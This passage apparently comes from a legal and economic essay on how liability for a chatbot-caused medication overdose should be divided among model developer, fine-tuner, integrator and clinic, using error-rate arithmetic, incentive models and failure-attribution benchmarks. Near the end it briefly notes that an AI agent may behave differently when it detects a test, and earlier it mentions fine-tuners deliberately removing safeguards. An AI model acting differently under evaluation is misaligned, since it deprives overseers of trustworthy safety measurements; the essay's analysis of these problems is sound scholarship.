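The one-third threshold is far above the amount of computation used in ordinary fine-tuning. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁴. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples. If the model had 200 billion parameters and each example had 500 tokens, fine-tuning on that many examples would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about a millionth of the threshold.

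The amount of compute also doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless training. Domingues and colleagues trained models on good and bad answers to the same prompts, using the same settings, and only the bad answers had much effect. Even with identical bad data, some models changed far more than others. Compute is also a poor measure of gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in its training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training.

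The Commission can fairly reply that it was deciding who must write documentation. A firm can estimate its compute before it starts, but it must test its model to learn how risky it has become. A low threshold would also burden a huge number of small firms. Williams and colleagues counted more than 900,000 models on the website Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. These reasons support a simple rule about documentation but give little support for using that rule to divide damages. According to the FAQ, the guidelines apply only to the AI Act and do not bind courts even there.

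Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines compute with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that a modification creates or increases. They also propose that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should become a new manufacturer under the Directive. This second proposal depends on the broader test, because if courts aligned the two laws but kept the one-third threshold, almost no fine-tuner would become a manufacturer by modifying a model, however dangerous the result.

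### Zhang's capability reconfiguration liability

Leyi Zhang would start from what fine-tuning does to a model's behavior. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it changes the limits of what the model will do, its risks and its suitability for a task. Liability would then have five elements, which might apply to the overdose case as follows.

1. Control-capability is the basis of attribution. The fine-tuner answers for behavior it had the power to control, such as the effect of its training on warnings.
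2. A dynamic duty of care covers the whole fine-tuning lifecycle. The fine-tuner would have to test the model before and after training and respond to problems once the chatbot was in use.
3. A separate regime governs liability for data. Errors in the medical training material could make the fine-tuner liable even if its training method was sound.
4. An objective standard of foreseeability applies when capabilities expand. A court would ask what a reasonable fine-tuner would have expected, whatever this one believed.
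5. The fine-tuner must disclose risks and keep records. It would have to warn the integrator that the model now gave fewer warnings.

Zhang sees the EU's rules on substantial modification as a step toward this position. Zhang thinks China's rules on generative AI offer general principles but no specific way to assign liability to fine-tuners.

The fifth element would probably have helped the patient most, since an integrator that knew about the weakened warnings would have had a strong reason to add a dose check. The first is harder to apply because a fine-tuner controls its data and settings but not the base model, and the experiments suggest that the same data and settings can be nearly harmless on one base model and damaging on another. Control-capability is therefore a good reason to hold the fine-tuner liable for failing to test the result, but a weaker reason to release the developer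 from liability.

### Why the percentages add up to more than 100

Suppose, leaving aside the integrator and the clinic, that the base model confirms a wrong dose in 2 of every 1,000 questions that contain one, and the fine-tuned model does so in 40. Without the fine-tuning, 38 of the 40 errors, or 95 percent, would disappear. Epidemiologists call this an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not occur if a particular cause were absent.

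Suppose the same fine-tuning would have produced only 10 errors on a more robust base model. That model would then have prevented 30 of the 40 errors, or 75 percent. The developer will cite the earlier figure of 95 percent, and the fine-tuner will cite the 75 percent. Both figures are correct, although they add up to 170 percent.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many errors needed both the weak base and the fine-tuning, so they count in both. Calculating how many also requires the number of errors the sturdier base makes without fine-tuning. Suppose it makes 1.

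| Base model | Errors per 1,000 without fine-tuning | Errors per 1,000 with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 40 |
| Sturdier | 1 | 10 |

One of the 40 errors would have happened without either flaw. The weaker base alone adds 1, and the fine-tuning alone adds 9. If neither flaw ever prevents an error, the remaining 29 happened only because both flaws were present.

The patient can satisfy the but-for test against both firms, because her overdose would more likely than not have been avoided without the fine-tuning, and a better base model would also more likely than not have avoided it. The percentages do not determine how the firms should split her $1,000,000, which depends mainly on who pays for the 29 shared errors. The first three rows below divide the loss according to the 39 errors that the two firms could have prevented.

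| Method | Fine-tuner pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the shared errors to the fine-tuner | about $974,000 | about $26,000 |
| Charge the shared errors to the developer | about $231,000 | about $769,000 |
| Split the shared errors equally | about $603,000 | about $397,000 |
| Scale 95 and 75 so that they total 100 | about $559,000 | about $441,000 |

A rule that treats the fine-tuner as the sole maker of a new model gives roughly the result in the first row. It assigns the shared errors to whichever firm acted last, and nothing in the error rates justifies that. The third row is the Shapley value, which at least doesn't depend on the order in which the firms acted.

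The example also shows a weakness in a sensible suggestion by Hacker and Holweg, who describe every output as a joint product of the developer and the customizer. They recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can rerun a harmful request on it. If the base model answers properly, they would attribute the fault to the customization. Here, investigators using this test would clear the developer of 38 of the 40 errors, although a sturdier base model would have prevented 30. To be fair to both firms, investigators would also have to apply the same fine-tuning to another base model, as Domingues and colleagues did.

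These figures do not measure fault. The 95 percent compares the fine-tuner's training with no training, rather than with careful training. If careful training of the same base would have produced 6 errors, the fine-tuner's carelessness accounts for 34 of the 40, or 85 percent. The developer's 75 percent matters only if a reasonable developer would have built the sturdier base. If no one could have built it at the time, the developer owes nothing in negligence for failing to do so. If both firms were careless, a jury would do better to treat the fractions as evidence when setting relative fault than to adopt them as the shares.

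### Open weights and foreseeable modification

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it knows that strangers will modify them but not who or how. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Teichmann sees control as a reason to shift the burden to whoever deploys an open model, since the original provider can no longer supervise it. However, the developer chose to give up that control, and foreseeability is a reason to keep the burden on a developer that released its model partly so that people could fine-tune it.

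Developers also argue that a general-purpose technology has too many good uses for its maker to be held responsible for the bad ones. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this puzzling, because a technology's other uses do not make its harmful uses less harmful. They accept that the argument sometimes works and identify six factors that explain when it does.

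Developers still have responsibilities under the AI Act after they release a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that uploads a model to another company's website is the model's provider. Some open-source developers are exempt from documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk. The amended Article 25 also requires suppliers to agree in writing with providers of high-risk systems on what information and help the suppliers will give. Open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could sign such an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

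The Omnibus introduces a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is reasonably foreseeable "without requiring significant technical modification". Under the second test, a developer would be responsible for what people can easily make its system do, but not for what requires significant modification. The ban doesn't divide damages between parties, though courts could borrow the test to do so. They would then have to decide whether a cheap fine-tuning run is "significant", and the wording leaves open whether that depends on the effort or the result.

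American proposals can go further. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on what it can do after fine-tuning as well as before. Someone else's fine-tuning could therefore bring a developer's model under the bill, even though suppliers of sound components are generally not liable for what others do with them.

Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification. They concede that verified examples of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

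For accidents, a developer's duty could be fairly modest. Before releasing weights, the developer could fine-tune the model on a few ordinary datasets, including medical ones, measure how its warnings change, and publish the results. A developer that didn't do this would share the blame if ordinary medical training predictably weakened the model. If the developer had published a clear warning, it would have a good argument that a fine-tuner who ignored it should bear most of the loss.

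Responsibility is harder to assign when a fine-tuner removes safeguards deliberately, because a warning from the developer does not deter someone who wants them gone. If the developer was careless, it was in releasing the weights at all, so a court would have to weigh the model's danger against the benefits of open release. A developer that keeps its weights closed but offers fine-tuning through its API has a weaker defense, because it can test each customer's modified model and withdraw the dangerous ones.

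## Which rule makes each party invest in alignment

A developer deciding whether to test how medical fine-tuning changes its model's warnings will compare the cost of the test with the money it would save. Liability rules affect both this comparison and the compensation an injured patient receives. Economists therefore judge a rule partly by the alignment investment it produces, meaning spending on training, testing, safeguards and monitoring that makes a system behave as intended and avoid harm.

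### Two firms and a $6,000 precaution

Suppose an accident costing $1,000,000 has a 4 percent chance of happening. The developer and the integrator can each spend $6,000 on a precaution that halves the chance, whatever the other does.

| Who invests | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| One firm | 2% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
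| Both firms | 1% | $10,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 |

Society does best if both firms invest, but if they are strictly liable in equal shares, only one will. If the integrator has already invested, the developer's precaution would prevent another $10,000 of expected harm. But the developer pays for only half of that harm, so it would spend $6,000 to save $5,000, and it doesn't invest. The first precaution prevents $20,000 of harm and saves the firm that takes it $10,000, so one firm will still invest, though each would rather the other did.

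Unequal shares don't help, because a firm must bear more than 60 percent of the loss before the second precaution is worth buying, and two firms cannot both bear that much of the same loss. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström described the general difficulty as a problem of teams, in which people who share the result of joint work each bear the full burden of their own effort but receive only part of the benefit. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the economics of causation, likewise notes that there may be no way to divide a loss so that every party has the right incentive and the shares still add up to the harm.

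A court could charge each firm the full loss. Each would then save $10,000 by spending $6,000, so both would invest, but the court would collect $2,000,000 for a $1,000,000 injury. Ben-Shahar describes a version by the economists Miceli and Segerson in which each party pays the actual harm minus the harm that would have happened without its activity. Any excess over the victim's loss can go to the state as a fine.

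Overcharging can also lead firms to abandon a worthwhile product. If both firms invested, they would expect to pay $32,000 in precautions and damages for a chatbot whose true cost is $22,000. They would abandon it if it was worth $25,000 to them before these costs, although society would be better off with it. A single company that trained the model and built the chatbot would avoid the whole problem, since it would pay once and gain the full benefit of both precautions.

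### Putting the whole loss on the careless firm

Negligence law avoids the problem of teams because a careful firm owes nothing. Suppose a court considers it careless not to buy the $6,000 precaution. If the integrator buys it and the developer does not, the developer alone owes $1,000,000 after an accident. With a 2 percent chance of an accident, its expected liability is $20,000, so it is better off spending the $6,000. The integrator has the same incentive. But if both firms buy the precaution, the patient bears the loss in the 1 percent of cases where an accident still happens.

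The rule also depends on proof. If patients can prove the developer's carelessness only some of the time, the developer's expected bill is $20,000 times the chance of proof, which exceeds $6,000 only if that chance is above 30 percent.

If a careless firm pays only for accidents that its care would have prevented, patients must have a higher chance of proving their case for the firm to invest in alignment. When the integrator is careful, the developer's carelessness raises the risk from 1 to 2 percent, so half the accidents would have happened anyway. The developer's expected bill falls to $10,000, and it invests only if patients can prove their case more than 60 percent of the time.

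Ben-Shahar explains this narrower rule with an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. A stadium needs a 10-foot fence and the owner builds a 9-foot one. The owner should pay for injuries from balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, but not for injuries from balls that would have cleared a 10-foot fence too. A witness might be able to say how high a ball flew, but it is often unclear which chatbot accidents better training would have prevented.

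In practice, courts may be less strict. The legal scholars Stremitzer and Tabbach say there is evidence that courts often require proof only that carelessness raised the probability of harm, and then award full damages. Judge Calabresi reasoned this way in *Zuchowicz*. In the two-firm example, this relaxed rule brings the required chance of proof back down from 60 to 30 percent. If patients could prove carelessness half the time, the developer would invest under the relaxed rule but not under the narrow one.

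The relaxed rule makes a careless firm pay for some accidents it did not cause. This does little harm as long as courts can tell careful firms from careless ones. If courts often get this wrong, a careful developer also expects to pay for accidents it couldn't have prevented, and it may withdraw a useful product.

### Kornhauser and Revesz on shared damages

The law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz studied how the way a loss is divided affects care. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), they concluded that several of the rules courts used were inefficient. (A tortfeasor is someone who commits a tort.) Their 1998 survey, *Joint Tortfeasors*, explains the results with an example of two companies that dump hazardous waste at the same landfill, where each extra ton does more damage than the one before.

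If both companies can pay and courts set the standard of care correctly, negligence with joint and several liability leads both to take proper care. Several liability does not, because the careless company pays only in proportion to the waste it dumped, and nobody pays the share assigned to the careful company.

That result depends on dividing the loss according to waste. A jury using relative fault would assign nothing to a careful company, so the careless one would pay in full even under several liability. If a court instead used causal shares and assigned half the loss to a careful integrator because its chatbot was part of the causal chain, a careless developer's expected bill would fall from $20,000 to $10,000. This is a good reason for states that have abolished joint liability to prefer relative fault to causal shares.

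Joint and several liability also makes up for some failures of proof. Suppose a patient sues two equally at-fault firms over a $1,000,000 loss and has an independent 50 percent chance of winning against each. Under several liability, she can expect $500,000. Under joint and several liability, she recovers the full amount if she wins against either firm, so she can expect $750,000, and each firm's expected payment rises from $250,000 to $375,000. If the same evidence decides both cases, she can expect $500,000 under either rule. Kornhauser and Revesz use an example like this to study settlements, but it also applies to care, because firms take care to reduce their expected payments.

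Strict liability gives weaker incentives in the landfill model even when both companies can pay. Suppose the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total tons dumped, and the companies split it in proportion to their tonnage. If each company dumps 10 tons, the damage is $400,000 and each pays $200,000. If one company dumps two more tons, the damage rises by $84,000, but its own bill rises by only $64,000 because the other company pays the remaining $20,000. Something similar could happen if two firms' models both put errors into the same medical records and each error made the others more dangerous.

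### When the source is unknown

In the third variant of the overdose, nobody can tell which developer's model answered the nurse. Shavell (1985) showed in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* that, under such uncertainty, a threshold such as 50 percent can distort incentives, because a party whose probability of causation is always below the threshold never pays. As Ben-Shahar explains, Shavell's alternative is to charge each party in proportion to that probability. Over many cases, as with DES, each party then pays for roughly the harm it causes, so it has the right incentive to take care.

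The legal scholar David Kaye defended the threshold by arguing that it produces smaller errors. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a defendant caused a $100 loss. If the court makes the defendant pay nothing, the expected error is $40, because there is a 40 percent chance that it should have paid $100. If the court makes the defendant pay $40, the expected error is $48, because it pays $60 too little if it caused the loss and $40 too much if it didn't.

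Shavell's approach is better for preventing accidents. An AI developer may face the same kind of claim hundreds of times, and a rule that minimizes the error in each case can let the developer escape liability in all of them. Kaye's argument for such a rule is sound if each verdict is considered separately.

Market-share liability only approximates making each developer pay for the harm its own model causes. Suppose three equally risky models together cause $1,000,000 of harm a year, and Developer B's model answers 30 percent of queries. B could halve its model's errors for $60,000, which would prevent $150,000 of harm. Under market-share liability, B would save only 30 percent of that amount, or $45,000, which is less than the improvement costs.

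| How the court sets B's share | B pays before the fix | B pays after the fix | B saves | Does B invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of queries | $300,000 | $255,000 | $45,000 | No |
| Share of the risk | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

When shares are based on queries, B's competitors receive 70 percent of the benefit of its fix. Ben-Shahar credits this free-rider argument to the economist Anthony Marino and adds that the problem shrinks as a firm's market share grows. Developer A, with 50 percent of queries, would save $125,000 by halving its own model's errors, so it would pay for a $60,000 fix. Risk-weighted shares solve the problem for developers of any size, provided courts can measure how error rates change.

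### The rules at each layer

The but-for test can leave the developer and the fine-tuner with no reason to invest when their flaws duplicate each other, as in the second variant of the overdose. Suppose the integrator has left out the dose check. The chance of an overdose is 4 percent if the base model, the fine-tuning or both are flawed, and 1 percent if neither is. The developer and the fine-tuner can each remove their own flaw for $6,000.

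If both flaws are present, neither firm is liable under the but-for test. A firm that fixed its flaw would spend $6,000 and save nothing, so both may stay careless. Both being careful is also stable, because a firm that became the only careless one would be liable.

The NESS test removes that trap. Under it, both careless firms are causes, so if they split the loss equally, each expects to pay $20,000. Either firm can avoid that by spending $6,000. The other then expects to pay the whole $40,000, so it has even more reason to spend the $6,000 too.

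This works less well if the integrator also pays and the court uses Shapley values. The developer and the fine-tuner would each owe a sixth of the loss, an expected $6,667. That justifies a $6,000 fix only if patients can prove carelessness at least 90% of the time. Relative fault would usually give both firms a stronger incentive. This is another reason to use NESS to decide who is liable, but not to base the shares on causation.

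| Party | But-for test | NESS test | Market-share liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gives no incentive if another flaw was sufficient or the source is unknown | Also covers duplicate flaws | Covers unknown sources, but weakly for small developers unless shares reflect risk |
| Fine-tuner | Gives no incentive if the base model's flaw was sufficient | Also covers duplicate flaws | Helps only if several fine-tuners could have supplied the model |
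| Integrator | Works in all three variants | Same result | Unnecessary, because the victim can identify the integrator |
| User | Works if a reasonable check would have caught the error | Same result | Unnecessary, because the victim can identify the user |

The choice of test therefore matters mostly for the developer and the fine-tuner. The missing dose check is a but-for cause in every variant, so the integrator's incentive depends on its share of the loss and whether it can pay that share.

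That share can be fairly small. In the earlier comparison of fault, the integrator could have prevented $200,000 of expected harm by spending $20,000 on a check, and the fine-tuner could have prevented $900,000 by spending $300,000. If neither firm's figures depend on what the other does, even strict liability would lead both to invest as long as the integrator bore more than 10 percent of the loss and the fine-tuner more than a third, which is possible at the same time. The problem of teams arises only when precautions are expensive compared with the harm they prevent, as in the example where each firm needed to bear 60 percent.

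Clinics may need only a small share too, because a second nurse could check the most dangerous answers in less than seven hours a year. A clinic with no share would have little financial reason to arrange even that.

None of the three tests gives the integrator a direct reason to record which model answered. Ben-Shahar describes a proposal by the legal scholars Porat and Stein that would make a party pay for creating uncertainty about the cause of a harm, or for failing to prevent that uncertainty when it was best placed to do so. This would give an integrator a reason to keep logs.

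### Firms that cannot pay

A judgment-proof firm cannot pay what a court awards, so liability only partly deters it, as in Ramakrishnan's example of a $5 billion developer. In the two-firm example, a careless firm faces a 2 percent chance of losing up to $1,000,000. Even if proof is certain, the $6,000 precaution is worth buying only if the firm has more than $300,000 to lose. If the firm pays only for accidents that its care would have prevented, that threshold rises to $600,000. A large developer will usually have that much to lose, but a small fine-tuner may not. A large company could also put its riskiest medical work into a subsidiary with few assets.

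Joint and several liability makes solvent firms pay the share that insolvent ones cannot, which gives them a reason to choose their partners carefully. A developer that might have to pay for a fine-tuner's mistake could require the fine-tuner to carry insurance, or refuse to supply it. However, Kornhauser and Revesz found that when solvency is limited, neither joint nor several liability always produces better care than the other. One firm's insolvency can have a "domino" effect, because its partner, facing a larger bill, may act as if it were insolvent too.

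For example, suppose the fine-tuner is bankrupt, the integrator has $600,000, and there is a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cause a $1,000,000 loss. For $10,000, the integrator could buy a monitoring system that would catch the error sooner and reduce the loss to $700,000. Under joint and several strict liability, the integrator would lose its entire $600,000 in an accident with or without the system, so it has no reason to buy one. Under several liability with a half share, the system would reduce the integrator's bill from $500,000 to $350,000. The expected saving is $15,000, which is more than the system's price, so the integrator would buy it.

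The domino effect in this example arises because the precaution makes the accident less severe. If it only made the accident less likely, the integrator would always have at least as much reason to buy it under joint liability as under several liability, because it would have at least as much to lose in each accident. Many alignment measures, such as better training and dose checks, mainly prevent errors, so joint liability looks better for them than for monitoring that limits the damage after an error.

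### What insurance can fix

Compulsory insurance would ensure that money was available to compensate the patient. Its effect on firms' precautions depends on how the insurer sets premiums. In the two-firm example under negligence with certain proof, a careless firm's expected bill is $20,000 when the other firm is careful. An insurer that could see whether a firm had taken the precaution would charge a careless firm about $20,000 more, so the firm would invest. If the insurer charged every firm the same premium, an insured firm would save nothing by taking care.

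Insurers often deal with this problem through a deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. Here the deductible would have to be more than $300,000 to make the precaution worthwhile, and the firms that most need insurance cannot pay that much. For these firms, insurance improves safety only if the insurer inspects the system or makes particular precautions a condition of cover.

AI could also expose insurers to many claims at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, but one flawed model update could cause claims from every clinic that uses the model. An insurer would need enough capital to pay them all and would have little time to learn the risks of one version before the next replaced it.

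### Safety floors in two supply-chain models

Two recent papers model investment in AI supply chains directly. Both cover the effects of a regulator setting a minimum level of safety, but their conclusions differ on whether a weak minimum can do harm.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a "generalist" firm that trains a model and a "specialist" firm that adapts it. The firms first agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then chooses a level of safety, which the specialist can raise. Revenue grows with the final safety level, while each firm's cost grows with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

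If the firms split the revenue equally, the simplest version gives them these profits, where x is the generalist's safety level and y is the final level:

- Generalist: y/2 − x²
- Specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The generalist can choose to add nothing, because the specialist must supply all 0.49 itself or leave the market. The specialist stays, since it still earns slightly more than zero. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and a floor near the bottom of that range cuts safety by about a quarter.

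Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, at least one level of floor on the specialist alone will backfire in this way. Floors on both firms can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, final safety doubles to 1.0 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Without regulation, each firm would gain by doing less once the other had agreed to do more, so neither could trust the other's commitment and they would not choose those levels.

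*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result, using a model in which one provider supplies several competing firms. The firms lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen, while the provider gains from safety only by charging them more for a safer model. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because the firms keep part of the benefit when they bargain over fees.

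The shortfall can be large. If customers pay by subscription and also do some of their own safety training, the provider collects φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profits, where φ is its bargaining power and ρ measures how well its data transfers to the customers' tasks. If both are 0.5, it collects a quarter of that amount. Final safety doesn't fall, because the customers make up the difference, but each of them pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

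In Tsoy's model, a safety floor on either the customers or the provider raises investment or leaves it unchanged. A very strict floor can still make the technology unprofitable, and customers may then give it up or the provider may leave the market.

The papers disagree mainly because they assume different responses from downstream firms. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a specialist without a binding floor adds a fixed amount (0.25 in the example) to whatever it receives. If the generalist does less, the final product is less safe and earns less, so the generalist has a reason to invest. A floor on the specialist removes that reason. In Tsoy's model, firms instead top up to a target. If their target is 0.50, they reach it whether the provider supplies 0.25 or nothing, so a floor of 0.49 makes no difference.

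The timing of the bargain differs too. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the firms divide the revenue before anyone invests, so the generalist keeps the same percentage even if it cuts its investment. In Tsoy's paper, the provider invests before bargaining, so it earns a lower fee for a less safe model. Tsoy also notes that the earlier paper uses a stylized cost function and does not directly model downstream competition or the bargaining process.

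Tsoy's assumptions seem more realistic for large customers that test models and negotiate prices. Laufer and colleagues' assumptions may fit better where commercial terms are fixed in advance and a small integrator cannot easily replace safety work the developer left out.

Both papers are more informative about regulation than about tort law. A regulator's minimum standard applies before any accident, whereas a damages award requires an injured person, proof and a defendant who can pay. Laufer and colleagues' model contains no accidents or victims. The accident costs in Tsoy's model resemble liability, but the model excludes catastrophic risks, and its analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement.

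The backfiring result still suggests that if courts required care from integrators while a statute protected developers, developers could cut their own spending and rely on integrators to meet the standard. The RISE Act's protection for developers could have that effect, although its disclosure requirements might limit it.

### Contracts that change who pays

Moving liability from one firm to another may do little to improve safety. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that splitting a fixed amount of liability between the provider and its customers does not change how safe the system is, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Adding new liability can increase investment, but if accidents are hard to prevent, it may mostly reduce profits and leave less money for safety.

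This result requires the firms to bargain over safety work as well as price. In the two-firm example with equal strict shares, the firm that invests expects to pay $16,000 in total and the other $10,000. If both invested, each would pay $11,000. The first firm could offer the second $3,000 to invest too, which would reduce the first firm's total to $14,000 and the second's to $8,000. The problem of teams would disappear because both firms would gain from the deal.

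They can make that deal only if the first firm can confirm that the second has done the work. It is easy to confirm that software includes a dose check, but much harder to confirm that a developer trained its model carefully. A fine-tuner that sells to hundreds of customers is also unlikely to negotiate safety work with each of them.

Contracts can also weaken incentives. Suppose a negligence rule would lead both firms to invest, but the integrator has promised to cover all the developer's losses. The developer then saves nothing by taking care, so only the integrator invests, and the expected total cost rises from $22,000 to $26,000. The promise would do no harm if the integrator could recognize a safer model and pay more for it, since the developer's precaution would save the integrator far more than $6,000.

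A cap on liability can have a similar effect. If patients sue only the clinic, and the integrator owes the clinic no more than $20,000, then a 2 percent chance of an accident costs the integrator at most an expected $400, and it won't spend $6,000 to avoid that. Banning such caps helps most when customers cannot judge a supplier's safety. When they can, a ban may prevent the firm that can bear a risk more cheaply from accepting it for a fee.

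### Evidence on how firms respond

The two supply-chain papers offer no direct evidence about how real AI firms behave. Tsoy's results are mathematical. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of their game by computer, with different floors and revenue splits, which tests the model's consistency but not its accuracy. Kornhauser and Revesz mention a 1997 experiment on auditors' liability, but they discuss it in connection with settlements, not care.

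Research on other industries is more informative. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that complications of labor and cesarean sections fell after states limited joint and several liability and rose after states capped damages for pain and suffering. One likely explanation for the first result is that doctors took more care when patients could no longer collect the doctor's share from a wealthy hospital. If so, letting patients collect all their damages from a large AI developer could make smaller firms less careful, unless the developer seeks contribution from them.

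The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas companies to obtain financial guarantees, which made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. Some small producers, many with poor environmental records, left the market, and pollution problems declined. This supports compulsory insurance for small AI firms, though insurers know far less about fine-tuning than about drilling.

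How much a given amount of spending improves safety is also uncertain. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Liability applies to the companies behind the agents, and companies do respond to costs. But a company can weigh a $6,000 precaution against a $20,000 expected bill only if it has some idea how much the precaution reduces the risk. It can test a dose check by running the software on known overdoses. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, though, even a company that wants to invest may not know which precautions to buy.

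## What can be proved, and how that shapes the rules

A $6,000 precaution saves a developer money only if injured people can prove that the developer left it out. The overdose patient starts with her medical records, and the clinic may tell her that a chatbot confirmed the dose. Other companies hold almost all the rest of the evidence she needs.

| Defendant | What the patient must show | Main evidence | Who holds it |
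|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A careful firm would have found that the model accepts false premises, and fixing this would have changed the answer | Training records and test results | Developer |
| Fine-tuner | Its training weakened the warnings, and a careful firm would have noticed | Fine-tuning data, and tests from before and after training | Fine-tuner, and the developer if the training ran through its API |
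| Integrator | The chatbot had no dose check, and one would have caught the error | System instructions, software design and logs | Integrator |
| Clinic | The nurse should have looked the dose up | The conversation, staff rules and medical records | Clinic, and usually the integrator |

Evidence is harder to obtain and understand further up the chain. A programmer could explain the missing dose check to a jury in a few minutes. To prove a case against the developer, the patient would need internal test results and an expert who could say what better testing would have changed. The bankrupt fine-tuner may have deleted its data. The integrator and the clinic could end up paying because the evidence against them is easier to find, even if firms further up the chain were more careless.

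In the United States, a claimant can demand a defendant's documents through discovery, but usually only after filing a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. Some claimants have managed this. Ramakrishnan describes a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The suit alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. OpenAI holds most of the records that could show which account is right.

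The patient may not want all the evidence to come out. In the first variant, the jury assigned half the fault to the bankrupt fine-tuner, so under several liability she recovered only $500,000. If nobody could prove the fine-tuner's fault and the jury divided all the fault among the other parties in the same ratio as before, she would recover the full $1,000,000, and the integrator would owe $600,000, twice as much as before. The solvent defendants therefore have the strongest reason to investigate the fine-tuner, and as its business partners they may have better access to its records.

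### How well investigators can trace a failure

Researchers have tested automated tracing mainly on systems in which several AI agents work together. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. At best, language models reading the logs matched the experts' answers 53.5 percent of the time for the agent and only 14.2 percent for the step.

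The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and other inputs it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that these omissions make at least 21 percent of the cases impossible to resolve reliably. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete records, which let them measure how much each kind of evidence helped.

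| Evidence available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record, with the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping better records. Even so, a court that simply accepted the best tool's answer would blame the wrong component in a third of these cases.

Newer general-purpose models have not clearly solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, found the failing step in 11 to 32 percent of cases when they judged logs from the two benchmarks one step at a time. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, so stronger ones may do better. Specialized training helps. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a small 9-billion-parameter model and the software around it to the task.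 The adapted system beat the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 14 percentage points at naming the responsible agent in TraceElephant.

High scores need some caution. If the labeled errors tend to fall at predictable points in a log, a tool could score well by guessing the position without analyzing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a tool improves on a baseline that uses position alone. A judge deciding whether to admit a tracing tool's results as evidence should ask for the same comparison.

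Human experts are slow by comparison but affordable in a large case. The three who labeled Who&When spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, which would be a trivial expense beside a $1,000,000 claim. The overdose patient would find it harder to get the records than to pay someone to read them. But the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for several expert views of the same failure, since a complex failure may not have one correct explanation.

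Some of that disagreement is about responsibility, not facts. Zhang and colleagues count an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is a but-for test. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. Chen and colleagues instead blame a component that was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it. Suppose the clinic's chatbot had included a checking agent that approved the 50 milligrams. The model that gave the answer would be at fault under the first rule, and the checker under the second. If different firms supplied the two components, an expert witness who used either benchmark's definition would be implicitly choosing which firm to blame.

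In the actual overdose case there was no checker. An investigator who looked only for a bad step in the log would find the model's answer and the nurse's question, but no entry for the integrator's omission. That omission matters because faults in a system's design can be as serious as a model's errors. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study that found this in more than 1,600 logs from multi-agent systems. It also warns that agents can fail silently, so that an early mistake shows its effects only many steps later.

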